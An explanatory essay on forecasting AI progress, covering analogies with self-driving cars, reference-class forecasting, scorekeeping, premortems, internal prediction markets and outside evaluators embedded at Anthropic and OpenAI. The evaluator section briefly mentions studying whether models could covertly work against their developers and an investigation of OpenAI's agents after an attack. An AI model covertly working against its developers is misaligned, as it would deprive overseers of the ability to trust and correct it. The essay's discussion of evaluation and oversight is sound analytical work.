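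METR's tasks are mostly software problems that a computer can grade, so horizons for other work could be much shorter. Skilled people also fail at some long tasks, and an employer may not need an agent to be more reliable than those people.

### Which uses resemble driving?

Self-driving cars are a good comparison for language models in tasks where mistakes are serious, nobody can undo them, and there is no time to check the model's decisions before it acts.

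| Use of AI | Cost of a mistake | Can someone undo it? | Can someone check it first? | Is driving a fair comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email or a trial version of an app | Low | Yes | Easily | No |
| Writing a legal brief | High | Usually, until a lawyer files it | Citations easily, arguments less so | Only if nobody checks it |
| Changing a bank's payment software | High | Partly, since stolen data can't be recovered | Tests catch many mistakes | Partly |
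| Choosing the direction of a research project | Months of wasted work | Mostly | With difficulty | No |
| Running a power grid without supervision | Very high | Often not | Rarely in time | Yes |

Research could still be slow to automate, but for a different reason. Engineers know that something went wrong when a car crashes, but a research agent that follows a bad idea, like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study, doesn't fail as obviously. Such mistakes are usually less harmful than crashes but harder to learn from.

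Checking also works only if people do it. Brooks mentions lawyers who used language models to write briefs containing invented precedents, which they could have caught by looking them up. The experience of self-driving cars does carry over here, because reviewers may stop reading carefully as an agent's mistakes become rarer, just as Uber's operator in Tempe stopped watching the road. A company that moves from supervised to unsupervised AI may find that its reviewers had become less useful than it thought.

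Companies can sell supervised AI for years before it is reliable enough to work alone, so workers and employers have some time to adapt. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The history of self-driving cars supports him, since Google's first successful 100-mile drives didn't put taxi drivers out of work.

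But the delay in self-driving cars wasn't permanent. Waymo's paid rides grew tenfold in less than two years, after most of its early rivals had closed. A forecast in early 2024 that those closures meant another decade of stagnation would have been badly wrong. Language models could spread faster once they are reliable enough for a job, because a developer doesn't have to build a car for each new customer.

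## Which practices improve calibration, and how well do they work?

A forecaster who relies only on the precedent of driverless cars can be as wrong as a developer who ignores it. Looking at many past cases is safer. Researchers have tested this and several other ways of improving forecasts, each of which corrects a different error.

### Reference-class forecasting

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was part of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. As he recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the members privately wrote down how long they thought the rest of the work would take, and their estimates centred on two years. He then asked a colleague, a curriculum expert who had also just estimated about two years, how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on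 and finished eight years later.

The colleague knew the outside view but hadn't thought to use it. Reference-class forecasting requires forecasters to use it, mainly to correct the planning fallacy. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds out how far each one overran, and adjusts the new estimate to match. Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in 1979, but Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, writes in *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) that neither he nor Kahneman knew of a genuine example of its use before 2004.

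That example was Line 2 of the Edinburgh tram. Its planners expected it to cost £320 million, made up of a £255 million base cost and about 25% more for risk and optimism. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that the reference class was 46 comparable rail projects, half of which had overrun by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 57%. On that basis, the tram line had an even chance of costing more than £357 million (255 × 1.40) and a one-in-five chance of costing more than £400 million (255 × 1.57). The planners had argued that their project deserved a smaller allowance than usual. The engineering firm Ove Arup, which reviewed the plan on the Scottish Parliament's behalf, found that the justification "would appear to be weak", as quoted in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013).

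Edinburgh opened one shortened line in 2014, years late, for about £776 million against a budget of £545 million. The line combined parts of two planned routes, so its cost isn't a direct test of the 2004 forecast. Flyvbjerg lists Crossrail, a London railway, as the most expensive project to use the method. It opened in 2022, more than three years late, and cost about £19 billion against a budget of £16 billion. A forecast that allows for a one-in-five chance of an overrun should sometimes be followed by one, so a single case like this is weak evidence about the method.

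Comparisons across many projects are better evidence. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested reference-class forecasting against the usual methods on real projects and found it the most accurate for cost and time. The usual methods often estimate the median cost well but still lead to large overruns, according to *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, a review for the UK government. This suggests their main fault is overprecision.

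The UK has required reference-class forecasting for major projects since 2003. Park points out in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* that the method was meant to correct honest mistakes, whereas politics also affects public projects. Flyvbjerg argues that it works against deliberate exaggeration too, because it relies on what past projects cost rather than on what a new project's promoters claim.

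That defence fails if the promoters can choose the reference class. Chapman found that Swedish road and rail projects typically overran by only 2.7%. If Edinburgh's planners had used that figure, their central estimate would have been £262 million instead of £357 million, and they could have said they were taking the outside view.

### Written criteria

Written criteria stop developers from reinterpreting a target after they miss it. Brooks has kept the original wording of his 2018 predictions and changes only a column of comments beside them.

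Fixed wording is useful because the meaning of words drifts. Brooks writes that people first imagined a "self-driving car" as a family car that would take its owner anywhere, but now use the term for taxi services. An executive who promised the family car by 2021 could claim today's robotaxis as a late success. A fair scorer would judge the forecast by its author's original meaning and note separately how it would do under the new one. Adding a third category afterwards, as Brooks did with "hemming and hawing", preserves useful information but lets forecasters reclassify their misses.

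Precise wording can also go out of date. One of Metaculus's tests for "weakly general AI" is a conversation test of the type that would win a silver Loebner Prize. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest last held in 2019, so a forecaster who is right about the technology may still have to argue about how its judges would have ruled. It therefore helps to name both the criteria and a judge who can interpret them.

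Nobody seems to have tested whether written criteria improve calibration on their own. But without them forecasters can't keep score.

### Keeping score and training

Brooks's scorecard is more honest than most, but it has gaps that anyone copying it should fill. Most of his forecasts have dates but no probabilities, so he can't calculate a Brier score. His record also depends on which forecasts he chose to publish. In 2018 he almost predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he had no expertise in the subject, which was wise but kept a probable miss off his record. He also made no specific prediction about SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches then grew by 38% a year, far faster than he foresaw. One of his newer predictions, that robot hands will remain "pathetic" compared with human ones beyond 2036, will be hard to score.

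Regular feedback can improve people's calibration. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people answer sets of 200 questions, say how sure they were of each answer, and then see how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Nearly all the improvement came right after the first set. Weather forecasters, who learn every day whether it rained, are well calibrated about rain.

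A company that launches a product every three years gets about three chances a decade to check its launch forecasts, which is too few to learn from. It could get more by forecasting smaller events, such as whether the system will pass a particular test within a month. Twenty engineers who each make five such forecasts a month would produce 1,200 results in a year. Engineers who are calibrated about next month's test may not be calibrated about a launch, but the forecasts would at least show which of them say 90% when they should say 60%.

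The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped run. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. The researchers randomly chose some of them to receive less than an hour of training in habits such as starting from a base rate and averaging several estimates. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report that the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters' scores in each of the four years.

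A 10% improvement would lower a score from 0.20 to 0.18. That is worthwhile for an hour of training, but it would not make a bad forecaster good. The volunteers had no product to sell, and most of the questions had answers within months. The training addresses honest error, and there is no comparable evidence that it helps founders forecast their own products.

### Considering the opposite and imagining failure

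People who have settled on an answer tend to think of reasons for it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people to write down a reason their answer might be wrong, and this improved their calibration. Writing down a reason it might be right made no difference, presumably because they had already thought of one.

The most direct remedy for the motivated handling of evidence that Mele describes is to ask whether you would have judged a result the same way if it had come out the opposite way. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies on whether it deters murder. Those told to be as objective as possible still favoured the studies that agreed with them, but the bias disappeared among those told to ask themselves this question. An engineer whose car completes a test drive can ask whether she would have called the route unrepresentative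 if the car had failed. If so, she should give its success little weight too.

In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its project has already failed and each member writes down why. This makes it easier for doubters to speak. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism did. But the experiment didn't measure whether the lower confidence was more accurate, and a premortem could make an already realistic team too pessimistic.

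Listing possible disasters may also leave the forecast unchanged. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) found that people who had imagined pessimistic scenarios for their own tasks largely disregarded them when predicting completion times. A team should therefore assign a probability to each cause of failure and check that its launch forecast is consistent with those probabilities. If it sees four independent problems, each with a 15% chance of stopping the launch, the chance of avoiding all four is about 52% (0.85⁴).

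### Forecasting markets inside companies

Managers often soften bad news as they report it upward. A forecasting market lets employees' estimates reach senior leaders without managers having a chance to inflate them. Employees trade a contract that pays, for example, $1 if a product launches by December. If it trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively give the launch about a 30% chance.

In the 1990s, Siemens used a prediction market to forecast whether a software project would meet its deadline. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) reports that the traders correctly expected the company to miss the deadline, while its planning tools suggested that it could meet it.

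Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed company. The markets' forecasts had up to 25% lower mean squared error than those of the companies' own experts. But Google's traders were too optimistic about Google. An earlier study of the same market found that this bias was worse among new employees and on days when the company's shares had risen. More experienced traders bet against the bias, and it shrank over time.

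An internal prediction market can correct for managers distorting information, but it can't supply information that nobody in the company has. If a company has hired mostly optimists, most of the traders will be optimists too. Managers must also be willing to let the whole staff see a market price that implies a 30% chance for a launch management has announced as certain.

### Outside evaluators

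People who gain from a favourable result are more likely to report one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a way to reduce this bias in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories then polluted less.

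AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access, but the companies still choose the evaluators. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access."

Anthropic began embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation, and the two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess.

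METR's arrangement is closer to what Amodei described. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

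OpenAI announced four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Apollo, for instance, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Broadly like that of internal risk staff | Selected models, training data and records |
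| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Publishing | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact narrow categories | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied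 that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

By late November, Anthropic had largely carried out its commitment with one evaluator, and OpenAI had started a more limited pilot. Both programmes mainly concern safety, but they could also improve a company's judgment of what its systems can do, as an earlier METR investigation shows.

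That investigation was separate from the September commitment, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. Over 11 weeks, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The two numbers measure different things, but anyone who had taken the first as the speedup in progress would have overestimated it by a factor of about six.

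METR also found the company's public account too reassuring. The August Risk Report had said that research was not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate of the speedup just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, reporting only whether it falls above or below leaves out most of what the company knows.

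However, outsiders can't fully check METR's work and have to trust its judgment about evidence they can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which may be a good reason to withhold them.

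Evaluators can also run short of time. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers'.

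### A worked forecast

Suppose a company builds an AI agent that settles household insurance claims. The agent handles 20 claims perfectly in a demonstration, and the team announces that unsupervised use is two years away. When asked for probabilities, the team gives an 80% chance of reaching unsupervised use within two years and a 95% chance within six.

One possible reference class is driverless car projects that had given impressive demonstrations. Google took about nine years from completing its test routes to carrying passengers without a driver, and Tesla took about nine from its video. Cruise took about five years from its first videos of San Francisco drives to public rides. Uber and Argo AI closed or sold their projects without offering a public driverless service. None of the five projects succeeded within two years of its demonstration, one did within six, and three did within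 ten.

The team objects that its agent is software and prefers a class of five office programs, invented here for illustration. Three of the programs reached unsupervised use within two years, a fourth reached it within six, and the fifth never did.

With only five cases, the raw fractions are too extreme. None of the driverless projects succeeded within two years, but that doesn't make success impossible. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

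probability = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

For the driverless projects, this gives a 1/7, or 14%, chance within two years. The forecaster then combines this with the team's own estimate of 80%, which gets only a quarter of the weight because of the planning fallacy. The result is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 14% = 31%.

| Unsupervised use within | Team's estimate | Driverless class alone | Combined | Office software class alone | Combined |
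|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 80% | 14% | 31% | 57% | 63% |
| 6 years | 95% | 29% | 45% | 71% | 77% |
| 10 years | 95% | 57% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

Changing the reference class can double the two-year forecast, from 31% to 63%. Giving the team's estimate half the weight would raise the forecast from 31% to 47%. Leaving out two failed projects, Uber and Argo AI, would raise the driverless class's estimated chance of success within ten years from 57% to 80%.

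"Unsupervised use" is still too vague to score. The team could instead predict that by 31 December 2028, the agent will correctly decide at least 990 of 1,000 household claims, with no employee reading a claim before the company pays or refuses it. An outside assessor would draw the claims at random from everything customers send in, including handwritten and disputed ones, and would judge the decisions. Any claim the agent passes to a person would count as a failure.

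Writing this down may change the team's mind. Perhaps it had been thinking of typed claims for broken windows, and lowers its estimate to 60%. The combined forecasts then fall to 26% with the driverless class and 58% with the software class. These are the Brier scores for each forecast if the agent passes the test and if it doesn't:

| Forecast | Agent passes | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Team's first estimate, 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
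| Team's restated estimate, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Combined with office software, 58% | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Combined with driverless cars, 26% | 0.55 | 0.07 |

If the agent passes, the team's judgment will look better than the comparison with driverless cars, but one result is weak evidence. The company would learn more by applying the same method to 20 projects and comparing the average scores.

### Where these methods go wrong

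Even an honest forecaster may have too few cases for a precise estimate. Five driverless projects without a success in two years are consistent with a true success rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. Flyvbjerg concedes that a suitable reference class is harder to find for new technologies, but thinks these projects are the most likely to benefit from one because their planners are likely to be the most biased. Both points seem right. The forecaster can report a range across several classes, such as 26% to 58%, and let someone with no stake in the project choose the classes before anyone looks up the outcomes.

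Incentives are harder to fix. If two teams compete for the same budget and one forecasts an 80% chance of success while the other forecasts 26%, the more candid team may lose the money. It may also worry about lawsuits, since a private forecast of 26% would be useful evidence against an executive who had publicly promised success. A company could reduce the budget problem by having the same independent forecaster adjust every team's estimate, so that no team gains by giving a high estimate.

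Speaking openly to outsiders can also be risky. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, evaluators learn less from employees who think they could lose their jobs for talking.

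People who have learned to distrust bold claims can distrust them too much. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up Anthropic's work substantially. By his account, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These were careful people without a product to sell, and METR's own trial had given them good reason to doubt claims about productivity.

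Forecasters should start from a base rate and move away from it when good evidence arrives. Suppose that after six months the insurance agent gets 97% of a random sample of claims right, and that this result is three times as likely for an agent that will pass the final test as for one that won't. A forecaster who began at 26% had odds of 26 to 74. Multiplying those odds by three gives 78 to 74, or a 51% chance. Someone who still said 26% would be ignoring evidence, as the team did with the driverless cars.
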